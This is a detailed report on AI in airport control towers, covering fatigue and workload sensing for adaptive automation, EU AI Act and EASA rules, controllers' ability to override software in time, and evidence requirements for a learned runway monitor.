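An eye tracker records where a controller is looking, so software can check whether it is the right part of the runway. Other sensors record brain activity, heartbeat and sweating. Researchers use these signals to estimate how busy, alert or tired the controller is, and some want the system to act on the estimate. It might shorten explanations for an overloaded controller, make alerts more prominent for a tired one, or hand tasks back to one whose attention has drifted. Engineers call this adaptive automation. One example is TRUSTY's plan to adjust explanations to the controller's mental state.

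Systems that measure workload and fatigue suit quiet airports, where controllers may lose concentration between flights. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, cite a study in which people's ability to detect targets fell by 15% during 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, list traffic events and the controller's performance as alternatives to body signals for triggering adaptive automation. They argue that performance drops only after the controller is already impaired, and that someone supervising automation does too little for software to judge how well they are doing. Those are fair objections to measuring performance, but counting aircraft avoids both and needs no body sensors.

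### From a heartbeat to a changed display

The first step is to turn raw signals into features, which are numbers that may vary with the controller's state. Aricò, Reynal and colleagues (2019), in *How Neurophysiological Measures Can be Used to Enhance the Evaluation of Remote Tower Solutions*, recorded 16 controllers in a simulator for three minutes with two aircraft and three minutes with eight. All four features below changed significantly:

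| Feature | Sensor | Two aircraft | Eight aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of slow "theta" brain waves | Electrodes on the front of the head | 264 | 357 |
| Strength of faster "alpha" brain waves | Electrodes towards the back of the head | 80 | 91 |
| Heartbeats per minute | Electrodes on the chest | 72 | 77 |
| Blinks per minute | Electrode on the forehead | 16 | 14 |

Skin sensors pass a tiny current through the skin, which conducts better when a person sweats. Another common feature is the variation between heartbeats:

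RMSSD = square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals

If four successive intervals last 800, 820, 790 and 810 milliseconds, the differences are 20, 30 and 20, and RMSSD is about 24 milliseconds. The software also has to discard stretches of signal distorted by muscle movement or a loose electrode.

Next, a model learns which features go with which state. No sensor measures workload or fatigue directly, so researchers need recordings that somebody has already labelled. For workload, Aricò and colleagues labelled the recordings with two aircraft "easy" and those with eight "hard". A training procedure then chose weights for each controller separately, because brain signals differ between people. The result is an index:

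index = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + … + constant

With invented weights of 0.6 and 0.4, feature values of 0.9 and 0.5, and no constant, the index is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The last step is a rule for changing the display, such as hiding secondary information when the index stays above 0.7 for 30 seconds.

The quality of the labels limits how good the index can be. A model trained on scenarios with two and eight aircraft may detect how often the controller speaks or moves rather than workload, because speech and movement also increase with traffic.

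### Two experiments from 2019

After this calibration, the 16 controllers in the study by Aricò and colleagues managed simulated traffic at Muret, the small airfield that TRUSTY later used. Each worked for ten minutes with a normal display and ten with an augmented one. If an aircraft moved on the ground without permission, the augmented version played a sound from its direction. If there was a runway incursion, the controller's chair also vibrated.

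| Measure | Normal | Augmented | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a runway incursion | 41 seconds | 20 seconds | 0.03 |
| Response to an unauthorised movement | 58 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.00006 |
| Workload index from brain signals | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Workload questionnaire (0 to 100) | 39 | 42 | 0.28 |

The response times for the two displays are not comparable. Timing stopped with the normal display when the controller had dealt with the problem, for example by ordering a go-around, but with the augmented display it stopped as soon as the controller's head turned towards the event. Some of the apparent gain therefore comes from stopping the timing at an earlier step.

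Aricò and colleagues interpret the higher workload index as useful engagement, because performance did not suffer. That may be right, but they had also expected that good alerts might reduce workload, so either result could have counted in the display's favour. An expert observer's ratings are supposed to confirm the increase, but the printed averages fall from 79 for the normal display to 70 for the augmented one. The numbers may have been swapped. The index did not change the display in this experiment, but an adaptive system would need to distinguish engagement from overload, because the right response to one is wrong for the other.

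Di Flumeri and colleagues used a vigilance index to adjust the automation. Fourteen professional controllers supervised simulated approaches and departures at Munich on a radar display, so this was not a tower experiment. Each worked for 45 minutes with high automation throughout and 45 minutes with a system that checked their vigilance every five minutes. If vigilance was mostly low, the system required them to accept new aircraft and resolve conflicts by hand, answer questions about the traffic, and cover a larger area. The display also highlighted any aircraft that had flown 1.5 nautical miles since they last looked at it. When vigilance recovered, the system restored high automation.

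The controllers spent 39% of the time in the "low vigilance" state with the adaptive system, compared with 60% under constant high automation (p = 0.002). Average vigilance fell by 21% between the first and last five minutes with the adaptive system, and by 50% under constant high automation.

However, the researchers used the same index to trigger the changes and to measure their success. To calibrate it, they had each controller watch automated traffic for 15 minutes and assumed that vigilance was high in the first five minutes and low in the last five. During the first five minutes, they also asked the controller two questions about the traffic. The low-automation mode included similar questions, so it may have raised the index partly by recreating the conditions that the researchers had labelled as high vigilance.

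Eye tracking gives some independent support, because controllers looked at new aircraft sooner with the adaptive system (p = 0.045). But having to accept those aircraft by hand would also give them a reason to look. None of the questionnaire results differed significantly, and the researchers did not measure how well the controllers worked. They acknowledge that they should also have tested switching the automation at random times. Without that comparison, the benefit may have come from giving controllers more to do, not from using brain signals to time the switches.

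Sebastiani and colleagues studied ten professional controllers in the same kind of simulation and classified their vigilance with up to 84% accuracy. Reducing the number of electrodes from 16 to two lowered accuracy only slightly, so the equipment could become less awkward.

### Predicting awareness and detecting fatigue

In two later studies in simulated remote towers, researchers at the Civil Aviation Flight University of China analysed data from eye-tracking glasses and a heart sensor, but no brain signals. In both studies, the controller's display did not change in response to the measurements.

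Pan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers*, tried to predict situational awareness in six instructors and 30 trainees. During each of ten scenarios, an experimenter asked two questions, such as how many aircraft were on a certain taxiway or whether a conflict was likely. The answers provided the labels:

score = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × (1 − normalised response time)

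A correct answer with a normalised time of 0.5 scores 0.85. The study's 720 recordings match 36 people answering two questions in each of ten scenarios, so each label apparently depends on one answer. If so, a wrong answer scores at most 0.3, a correct one scores at least 0.7, and a lucky guess on a yes-or-no question counts as good awareness.

The best model had an adjusted R² of 0.78, meaning that it accounted for about 78% of the variation in the scores. Pan and colleagues got this figure by dividing the recordings into ten parts and testing the model on each part after training it on the other nine. They do not mention keeping each person's recordings together. If the split was random, about 18 of a person's 20 recordings would be in the training data, and the model could learn that someone with a certain resting heart rate usually answers well. Pan and colleagues report no results for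 people who were not in the training data, so we do not know how well the model would work for a new controller.

The model also associated frequent visits to the flight-plan display with lower awareness. Pan and colleagues suggest that this may reflect confusion, but the controllers at Sundsvall double-checked wind and pressure readings when they took on a second airport. Software that treated checking as a sign of poor awareness could therefore misjudge a careful controller.

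Song, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream Fusion of Eye-Tracking and ECG Signals for Fatigue Detection*, tested their fatigue detector on people whose data was not used to train it. Six instructors and 28 trainees rated their fatigue from 1 to 7 after each scenario. The researchers cut the recordings into 7,766 five-second windows and labelled each window by its scenario's rating, as alert for 1 to 3 and fatigued for 5 to 7. They left out scenarios rated 4.

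| Test | Accuracy | Recall for fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Random windows from people also in the training data | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| People absent from the training data | 71.0% | 23.0% |
| The same people, after adjusting the model with 30% of their own windows | 84.9% | 40.2% |

As Song and colleagues warn, the first result is too optimistic. Neighbouring five-second windows overlapped by three seconds, so nearly identical data could appear in both training and test sets. The model could also succeed by recognising a person or scenario instead of fatigue.

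For new people, average recall dropped to 23%, and the median was 0.66%. So for at least half of the participants, the detector missed nearly all fatigue or there was none to detect. The 71% accuracy is misleading because 66% of all windows were labelled alert, and software that never reported fatigue would have been right about all of them.

Song and colleagues also give an average recall of 67% for the left-out people who had any fatigued windows. Counting people without fatigue as zeros can't explain the difference between this figure and the 23% average. The median is above zero, so at most half the individual scores were zero, and removing them could at most double the average, to 46%. The two averages may come from different runs. Even with the 67% average, individual results range from 0% to more than 99%, so an airport could not know in advance which controllers the detector would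 work for.

Combining eye and heart data seemed to improve accuracy in the tests on familiar people. Accuracy was 88% with both, 80% with heart data alone and 73% with eye data alone. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.0625), but with only five pairs of results, the statistical test used could not have produced a lower p-value. Heart data alone had the highest recall, at 91%, so adding eye data made the detector miss more fatigue.

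The labels limit the reliability of all these figures, because a controller who became tired only in the last few minutes would have had the whole scenario labelled as fatigued. Heart rate variability is also hard to measure in five seconds, which contain only about six heartbeats at 72 beats per minute. Song and colleagues conclude that their detector is not suitable as a stand-alone fatigue alarm.

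### When the reading is wrong

A wrong reading does more harm in an adaptive tower than in a research report, because it changes what the controller sees. If a display gave extra prompts only when the software classified the controller as tired, 23% recall would mean that it withheld them for about 77% of the time the controller was tired. Di Flumeri and colleagues tested a similar system, which stopped highlighting neglected aircraft when it measured high vigilance. The automation then resolved conflicts itself, a backup that doesn't exist in a tower where people make every decision.

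A system that simplifies the display when workload rises could remove information during an emergency, because workload rises then too. In the experiment by Aricò and colleagues, the workload index averaged 0.46 during runway incursions with either display, far above its overall average. A rule triggered by a high index would therefore have tended to remove information during runway incursions, even if the index measured workload perfectly.

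Choosing how quickly the system should react is also difficult. A system that checks every five minutes would have been far too slow at LaGuardia, but one that reacts within seconds might rearrange the screen while the controller is looking for the van. It could also keep switching the automation off and on, because giving a bored controller more work raises vigilance, so the system restores the automation and the controller becomes bored again.

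Several safeguards could reduce these risks, but researchers have tested few of them:

| Safeguard | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|
| Never hide the live picture or runway alerts | Not tested |
| Average several readings before acting | Song and colleagues got steadier readings, but still missed fatigue in new people |
| Calibrate the model for each controller | Raised recall from 23% to 40% in the study by Song and colleagues, probably an optimistic figure |
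| Show the current mode and let the controller override it | Not tested |
| Return to a standard display if a sensor fails | Not tested |
| Suggest a break or a colleague's help and leave the display alone | Not tested with these sensors |

The first safeguard matters most because it limits the harm from every kind of wrong reading. The last safeguard would keep the decision with people, as in the European trials where supervisors asked controllers whether they wanted help.

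None of these studies deliberately gave an adaptive system a wrong reading to see whether the controller noticed and recovered. Di Flumeri and colleagues came close during training, when they changed the automation level by hand, but they collected no data in that session.

### Consent and the EU's ban on emotion recognition

Volunteers in these experiments gave written consent, and Song and colleagues told their volunteers they could withdraw at any time. A controller whose employer introduces fatigue sensors has less freedom to refuse. Heart recordings may also reveal a medical problem, and because controllers need a medical certificate to keep working, some might reasonably fear that the recordings could end their careers.

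The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. The ban has no exception for workers who consent. *Recital 44*, published by the European Commission, gives the imbalance of power at work as one reason for the ban.

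Fatigue falls outside the ban because the Act treats it as a physical state. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of a system that detects a pilot's or driver's fatigue to prevent accidents. They don't mention air traffic controllers, but the same reasoning should apply to a detector like the one by Song and colleagues.

It is less clear whether the ban on emotion recognition covers measures of workload and vigilance. The Commission wants "emotion" interpreted broadly, and it counts brain signals, heart signals and eye tracking as biometric data, so choosing a different one of these sensors would not avoid the ban. In its examples from education, software may track where students look during an online exam, but it may not use eye tracking to infer emotional arousal or anxiety. The Commission also treats emotion recognition that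 infers students' interest and attention as prohibited. By analogy, software could check whether a controller has looked at the runway, but a stress index would probably need the safety exception.

That exception does not cover systems that detect burnout, depression or general wellbeing at work, according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the draft guidelines. There is a good case that it covers a stress index that prevents accidents on the runway. The case is weaker for an index of whether a controller accepts a tool, like the one in the heatmap experiment, because the Commission says that developers should not get around the ban by calling emotions "attitudes", and acceptance looks much like an attitude.

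Emotion recognition systems that are not covered by the ban still count as high-risk under the Act, which brings further obligations. A system that detects only fatigue would not be high-risk on this ground, but its owner would still have to follow data protection law.

How the employer handles the readings also matters. In one of the Commission's examples, a call centre may use emotion recognition for personal training if the human resources department never sees the results and they cannot affect promotion. A tower could similarly process the signals at the controller's desk, delete them after the shift and keep them from managers. But investigators might need those readings after an accident to find out why the display had changed.

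## European requirements for dividing work between controller and machine

Software that changes a display because it has classified the controller as tired takes over a small decision from the controller. EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts AI applications by how much of the deciding and acting the software does. The paper is guidance, not law, but it is the latest finished version of EASA's expectations for machine-learning systems.

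### Six levels, from 1A to 3B

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The controller, with information the software has gathered or analysed | The controller | The controller can disregard the information |
| 1B, assistance | The controller, with options the software proposes | The controller | The controller can reject every option |
| 2A, cooperation | The controller, or the software under the controller's direction | The software | The controller, for every decision and action |
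| 2B, collaboration | Both; the software makes some decisions alone | Both | The controller, for every action |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | The software | The software | The controller, after an alert and only where safety or security requires it |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | The software | The software | Nobody |

At level 2A, the person and the software follow a fixed division of tasks. At 2B, the division can change in real time, so they have to exchange information. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot that talks with the human pilot. In a September conference paper, EASA (2026) also lists a level 0, for software that analyses information without any direct user or link to a decision.

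A manufacturer classifies a system by the highest level it reaches, and assumes the higher level if in doubt. Only systems with a learned model get a level. The red lights in the pavement at LaGuardia signal drivers to stop without a controller's decision, but they follow a fixed rule, so they get no level.

Applied to five tower tools, EASA's definitions give these levels:

| Tool | Level | Reason |
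|---|---|---|
| Object label | 1A | It adds information to the picture |
| Runway alert | 1A, or 1B if it also proposes a go-around | It analyses the traffic but leaves the response open |
| Transcript that fills a flight strip | 1B if the controller confirms each entry, 2A if the software enters it unaided | The software may carry out the action |
| Suggested instruction | 1B | The controller chooses and speaks |
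| Automatic instruction | 2A to 3B | The level depends on how far the controller can still intervene |

The flight strip is the hardest to classify. EASA's example of level 1B is a pilot who confirms or amends a radio frequency suggested by the software. DLR's system changed the strip at once and accepted its own entry after ten seconds, which looks more like 2A. A manufacturer could reply that the controller had already made the decision by speaking, and that EASA allows some automatic actions at level 1. The rule for doubtful cases still favours 2A, which brings extra requirements for human-AI teaming.

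EASA sees no need for special explanations at level 1A, the low level given to the runway alert, because it expects the user's work to stay much as it is with existing systems. That is reasonable for a label, but less convincing for a learned alert, which can miss a van for reasons that no controller could guess from experience with fixed-rule alarms. The levels measure a tool's authority, but even a tool with none can do harm by failing to give a warning.

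EASA deals with the severity of failures separately, through software assurance levels from 1 (strictest) to 4. For now it will not accept machine learning in software that needs level 1 or 2, and it will accept models trained on unlabelled data only at level 4. Software that cleared vans across a runway by itself would probably need one of the stricter levels, so these limits could rule it out even if a controller supervised it.

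### Explanations for controllers and for engineers

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with the appropriate detail and timing. The appropriate detail and timing depend on who is asking.

Developers and certification authorities need to see how the model's inputs lead to its outputs, where it performs badly and whether its training data has biased it. Accident investigators and maintenance staff have similar needs. For image networks, EASA mentions maps showing which parts of an image influenced the result. A controller needs much less detail, but the explanation must be clear and help the controller judge whether the output fits the situation and anticipate what the system will do next.

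EASA suggests that an explanation might include the system's goal, the factors it weighed, the assumptions behind its training and the sources of its data. For a runway alert, the data source may be the most useful of these. A controller who read that only one camera had detected the van would know to check the radar display. A similar comparison exposed the false aircraft positions in the Delft experiment.

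Some explanation can come before controllers use the system, because training lets them work out the reasons for its behaviour themselves. EASA wants software to inform the user before it takes an action that affects the operation, and to give further details on request. In a time-critical situation, however, EASA sees "no need or benefit" in a real-time explanation, which agrees with what controllers told the TAPAS and ARTIMATION researchers. For most runway alerts, controllers would therefore get the explanation in training and after the event.

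EASA's guidance on how detailed explanations should be is more questionable. It wants designers to consider the user's expertise, the time available and the general trust in the system, and it expects users who trust a system to accept shorter explanations. A controller who trusted a detector too much would then get the least help in discovering its mistakes. Adjusting the detail to how well the detector works in the current weather would be safer. EASA also recognises that a good explanation can lower trust, for example by warning of a malfunction.

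The requirements on degraded performance are stricter. A system should estimate its confidence in each output and monitor whether its inputs are still within its operational design domain, the conditions it was built for. If conditions make the system unsafe to use, the controller must find out in time to act and must have been trained in what to do. For a camera-based detector, this could mean a warning that fog has reduced visibility below the tested range. Such a warning would also help fill the gap that ED-240A leaves on tracker failures.

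EASA wants the system's data recorded so that the air traffic provider can monitor safety, the manufacturer can detect changes in performance, and investigators can reconstruct accidents. Investigators need the order of inputs and outputs, and any signs that communication between the person and the software had broken down. This may require voice recordings or images of the controller's desk. At Haneda, such images might have helped to establish whether anyone looked at the warning. They would also show everything else the controller did, so they raise the same concerns about employers' access as fatigue sensors do.

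### Binding rules and drafts in December 2026

EASA is turning this guidance into rules through rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, start with a general framework and guidance on how to comply with it, followed by adaptations for each area of aviation. EASA intends to amend regulations on air traffic services, controllers' licences, ground equipment and aerodromes, among others.

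EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, which still have to be connected to the rules for each area of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would do this. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists neither a second proposal nor a final decision on the first.

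| Document | Latest known status | Effect on a tower tool |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation (EU) 2017/373 | Binding | The provider assesses every change to people, procedures and equipment |
| Regulations (EU) 2023/1768 and 2023/1769 | Binding | They cover the certification or declaration of air traffic equipment and the approval of its makers |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | It indicates what EASA may expect |
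| Concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 | None yet |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | None yet |
| Second proposal | Planned for 2026 | None yet |

The two 2023 regulations apply to equipment in general, and EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025) proposes updates to the guidance on them. EASA (2026) said when announcing the draft of Issue 03 that the draft adds level 3 and more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In early December, EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still called it "Proposed Issue 3". A company that now sells a learned runway detector therefore has binding rules to follow on changes and equipment, but no binding aviation rules written for machine learning.

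The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to parts of the plan. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it warns against rules that could be read as giving AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical work, and says people should remain the only decision-makers. That would exclude level 2B and above, as well as the automatic decisions possible at 2A.

The association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach their decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out most neural networks, including the video detector in TRUSTY. EASA accepts that people can't follow every calculation and instead asks for evidence about the model's training and limits. The association's demand is easier to apply, but it would exclude detectors that might find a van that has no transponder.

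EASA's proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be. It also requires safety-related models to be closed, like those of NATS, and each new version to be introduced as a controlled change. These restrictions reduce the harm from a faulty system, but they don't answer the pilots' question of who should decide.

The dispute may not affect towers for some time. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035. If that is right, a manufacturer would have good reason to keep the tool at level 1B by making controllers confirm each entry on a flight strip.

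### How the AI Act reaches a control tower

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight. These requirements apply to aviation indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amended Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's basic aviation law, to require the European Commission to take them into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI. EASA prepares the technical content of those rules, which is the purpose of NPA 2025-07.

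Under the amending regulation published by the Council of the EU (2026), the Commission may adapt the requirements to aviation but must not interfere with the sector's existing authorities and approval procedures. A national aviation authority would therefore check a runway detector under aviation rules. Until those rules exist, Article 108 places a duty on the Commission, not on the tower's operator or the manufacturer.

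That amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It added the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation law. The EU calls this a technical correction meant to cover the relevant rule-making powers in full. The Omnibus also postponed the Act's direct obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It did not postpone Article 108, which has applied since 27 July 2026.

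The duty covers AI systems that are safety components. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A runway alert clearly qualifies. The Omnibus exempts software that only assists users or makes a service more efficient, but not if its failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer might claim this exemption for automatic flight strips because they reduce the controller's manual input. That claim would be hard to defend, since a wrong call sign could make the controller believe that a different aircraft is on the runway.

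### HAIKU and its 160 questions

Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which is binding, requires providers to consider people in their safety assessments, but EASA acknowledges that it contains no human factors requirements for equipment design. Makers of large aircraft, by contrast, must design cockpits that help crews avoid errors and recover from them. For air traffic control, EASA refers designers to existing methods such as SESAR's Human Performance Assessment Process.

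HAIKU, an EU-funded research project, extended that process to AI. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes 160 questions in nine areas. The original process covers human abilities and limits, the interface, teamwork and communication, and the move from design into operation. The researchers added questions on topics such as trust, explanations and AI failures.

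A human factors specialist leads the review, together with the designer, an AI developer and at least one user who has tried the system in a simulation or mock-up. For each requirement, they decide whether the design meets it, whether it is irrelevant, or whether it is too early to judge. If none of these applies, the design has to change. There is no total score, so a good result on colours cannot compensate for a bad one on alerts.

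One test case was the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a tower assistant that suggests the order in which aircraft should use the runway at a single-runway airport. It shows each aircraft's place in the sequence as a number on its electronic strip. If an arriving aircraft flies faster than expected and leaves too little time for a departure planned before it, ISA moves the landing ahead of the departure, updates the numbers and, on request, explains that the gap has become too short. The controller still decides, so ISA fits level 1B.

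Kirwan and colleagues published ten of the team's answers on the interface: six "yes", three "yes/no" and one "not applicable". Four of them show how much depends on the team's judgement:

| Question, shortened | Answer | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Does the display present all required information without clutter? | Yes | Users found some of the explanations unclear |
| Is it clear when a situation has been resolved? | Yes | Some participants missed the arrows marking a new order |
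| Do alerts follow human factors guidance? | Yes/no | The next trial has to test this |
| Has anyone evaluated fatigue from sustained use? | Not applicable | The task requires no sustained performance |

The second "yes" is generous, because a controller who misses the arrows may continue with the old order. The answer on fatigue is also doubtful, since a controller would presumably use ISA throughout a shift. A stricter team might have asked for design changes in both cases. Kirwan and colleagues do not report whether two teams reviewing the same system would give the same answers.

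The next step was to draw what the controller and ISA each do, moment by moment, and then ask what could go wrong. The team worked through four situations:

- If the controller disagrees with a new order, ISA has to adapt to the controller's choice, and the controller has to keep track of what ISA is doing.
- If the connection to the display fails, the controller continues to see the old order. The display therefore has to show whether the connection is working.
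- If a flying school starts unannounced flights, the new aircraft get no automatic strips and do not appear in the order. ISA needs a way to include strips that the controller adds by hand.
- If the order changes while one controller is taking over from another, the newcomer has to understand it immediately. The team proposed adding a short briefing on ISA to the handover checklist.

Each analysis took only one to five days and produced useful findings. For the tower assistant, the lost connection is equivalent to a frozen picture. The flying-school case is worse in one respect, because ISA would be working normally and could give a sensible explanation for a sequence that left out a real aircraft.

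Kirwan and colleagues consider the method fit for purpose, and designers and users welcomed the changes it led to. But the team had applied it to only two of HAIKU's four operational test cases by then, and they give no figures on whether the changes reduced errors. The method is good for finding problems early, though it provides no estimate of how often controllers would miss a new order in live traffic.

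### Whether the controller can override in time

The first four levels assume that a controller can step in whenever the software is wrong. In its September 2026 paper, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

For an automatic runway instruction, the controller needs enough time for every step:

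time to notice + time to judge + time to speak + time for the driver to stop ≤ time available

At LaGuardia, the fire truck had passed the holding line 13 seconds after the controller cleared it to cross. Suppose software had given the clearance instead, and a controller needed three seconds to notice it, three to recognise the conflict and two to call the truck. If the driver then needed four seconds to react and brake, the total would be 12 seconds, leaving one to spare. A controller looking at a second airport, or waiting for another transmission to end, would be too late.

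The real controller had given the clearance personally and so did not need the first three seconds, but the order to stop still did not prevent the collision.

More time does not guarantee a good decision. Participants in the Delft experiment had 30 seconds to reject each suggestion, and most still accepted wrong ones, though not always because they believed them. The problem is harder at level 3A, because the controller intervenes only after an alert, and the software gives no alert if it doesn't detect its own error.

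In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA paper on electric air taxis, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues write that when a machine has the authority to act but a person is responsible for the result, the person has the additional task of monitoring the machine. EASA's level 2 creates this situation, since the software may decide and act while the user remains accountable. Neogi and colleagues add that people are poor *passive* monitors, so a controller who regularly has to act on the traffic may supervise better than one who only watches.

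The same paper, by Neogi and colleagues, also contains the best argument for keeping people involved. It cites an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of them, and in more than 45% of those cases there was no checklist or procedure for the malfunction, so a machine would have had none to follow. But the pilots in these incidents were flying regularly, and the researchers say there is little data on how a different division of tasks would affect people's ability to rescue a situation.

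Controllers' skill at overriding the software is harder to preserve than the override button. Suppose a tower has 20 runway crossings a day, ten controllers share the work equally, and the software that issues crossing instructions makes one dangerous error in 10,000. An error would occur about every 500 days, and each controller would face one about every 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. If the software were ten times as reliable, the average interval for each controller would be about 137 years, and most would retire without ever overriding a dangerous instruction in live traffic.

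EASA's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, presented by Waller, list the risk of de-skilling among the points of an ethics-based assessment and connect it with adapting training to AI. De-skilling would fit at least as well in the safety assessment, because an override depends on a controller who still has the skills to use it.

Simulator training could supply the missing practice, though trainees who know that a fault is coming will watch more closely than they would during normal work. Controllers could also work some shifts without the software and give every instruction themselves. This would maintain their skills in real traffic, but the tower would need enough staff to handle those shifts, which would reduce the savings that make automation attractive to small airports.

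## What evidence a learned runway monitor would need

Controllers can practise overriding a bad instruction, but they have nothing to override when a runway monitor misses a van. Protection against such misses therefore depends mostly on what the manufacturer and the airport find out about the monitor before it goes into service.

For ordinary software, manufacturers gather much of this evidence by tracing requirements to code. An engineer writes a requirement, such as that an alarm must sound when a transponder reports a position inside the runway outline, and breaks it into smaller requirements until each matches a few lines of code. Reviewers check that every requirement has matching code and that no code lacks a requirement. Testers then check that their tests have run every line.

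SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, explains why this doesn't work for a learned model. The training procedure produces the detailed design, which people can't directly understand or trace to the functions they asked for. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it is much the same whether the network detects vans or tumours, because the behaviour comes from millions of learned weights. Testing a single picture can run almost every line of code, so full code coverage is very weak evidence that the monitor will find a grey van in drizzle.

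EASA's alternative is learning assurance, which means evidence that a model's data, training and testing make it fit for its stated use. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements leading down to code and tests leading back up. EASA draws the development of a learned model as a W. The extra strokes stand for preparing data, training the model and verifying it before engineers install it on its final hardware and verify it again. Parts that don't learn, such as the radio receiver and the screen, still follow the V.

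### A hypothetical monitor and its domain

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a monitor to a remote tower with one runway. A video network finds aircraft and vehicles near the runway, and a speech network transcribes the controller, pilots and drivers. A third network combines their outputs and raises an alert when an aircraft or vehicle crosses the holding line without clearance. The controller decides how to respond, so the monitor would probably be at EASA's level 1A. It addresses one of the hazards EASA lists, the failure of the control service to detect a runway incursion in time. All the values given for this monitor are invented.

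The manufacturer first describes the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system has to work. It then defines the operational design domain of the learned part, which is usually narrower:

| Condition | Tower's operational domain | Monitor's design domain |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day and night | Day, and night with the runway lights on |
| Visibility | 300 metres or more | 800 metres or more by day, 1,500 at night |
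| Snow | Any snowfall in which the airport stays open | Light snowfall on a cleared runway |
| Objects | Anything on the runway | Aircraft and vehicles, but not animals or debris |
| Speech | Any pilot, driver or controller | English, in the accents covered by the test data |
| Camera | Any condition in which the controller can work | A clean lens, with set limits on blur and brightness |

One limit may depend on another, as the visibility row shows. EASA also wants the domain to include sensor properties, such as blur from a vibrating camera or microphone sensitivity.

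Airports already measure visibility, so the fog limits are easy to check. Limits on accents are harder to check, because no instrument measures accents and a controller can't refuse to talk to a pilot who sounds unfamiliar. The monitor would have to judge from the audio whether its transcript was reliable, and treat the message as missing if it was not. In DLR's trial, the live word error rate was almost twice as high for Austrian controllers as for Lithuanian ones, so unreliable transcripts could be common.

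*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a DLR publication, criticises EASA for giving only limited guidance on how to derive the learned part's domain from assumptions about the whole system. The criticism seems fair, because a controller understands "The airport stays open in snow", but an engineer can't work out from it how much of a van the snow may hide.

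### A requirement that a test can fail

A requirement that a monitor be "reliable" is too vague to test. A measurable requirement might be that when a vehicle or aircraft crosses the holding line without clearance, the monitor alerts the controller within two seconds in at least 999 of 1,000 cases. It would have to do so in each main condition of the domain, with no more than one false alarm a week. At LaGuardia, the collision came about seven seconds after the truck crossed the line, so an alert within two seconds would have left about five seconds to respond.

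The monitor's miss rate of 1 in 1,000 should come from the safety assessment. Suppose the airport has two unauthorised crossings a year and the controller, working alone, would miss one in 20. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the controller's, both will miss a crossing about once in 10,000 years. If fog or overreliance makes the controller miss half of the crossings that the monitor misses, the interval falls to 1,000 years. A manufacturer can't tell which interval is right by testing the monitor alone.

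### Data for fog, snow and accents

EASA asks the manufacturer to set quality requirements for the data before collecting it. These cover where each recording came from, how accurate the labels are, whether anything has corrupted the files, and whether the data represents the domain.

One way to look for gaps is to divide the domain into cells and count the examples in each. Three levels of light, four of visibility, three kinds of precipitation, four types of object and five distances give 720 cells. Adding ten accent groups gives 7,200. Many cells would be empty, and some would be impossible, such as those with a distance greater than the visibility. MLEAP, a research project whose findings EASA used, concluded that assessing completeness requires several methods and a lot of expert judgement in each case.

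Data can match normal operations and still be unsuitable for measuring safety. Suppose 1% of crossings happen in fog, and a monitor misses 5% of those and 0.03% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is about 0.08%, so it would meet a single requirement of 0.1% despite performing badly in fog. The requirement therefore has to apply to each condition separately.

The manufacturer then divides the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set saved for the end. For safety-related uses, EASA says the test set should share no data point with the others. This rule is too weak if applied literally to video, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical but count as different data points. It would be safer to test on days, vehicles and speakers that are entirely absent from the training data. The fatigue detector by Song and colleagues did far worse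 when tested only on people it had not been trained on.

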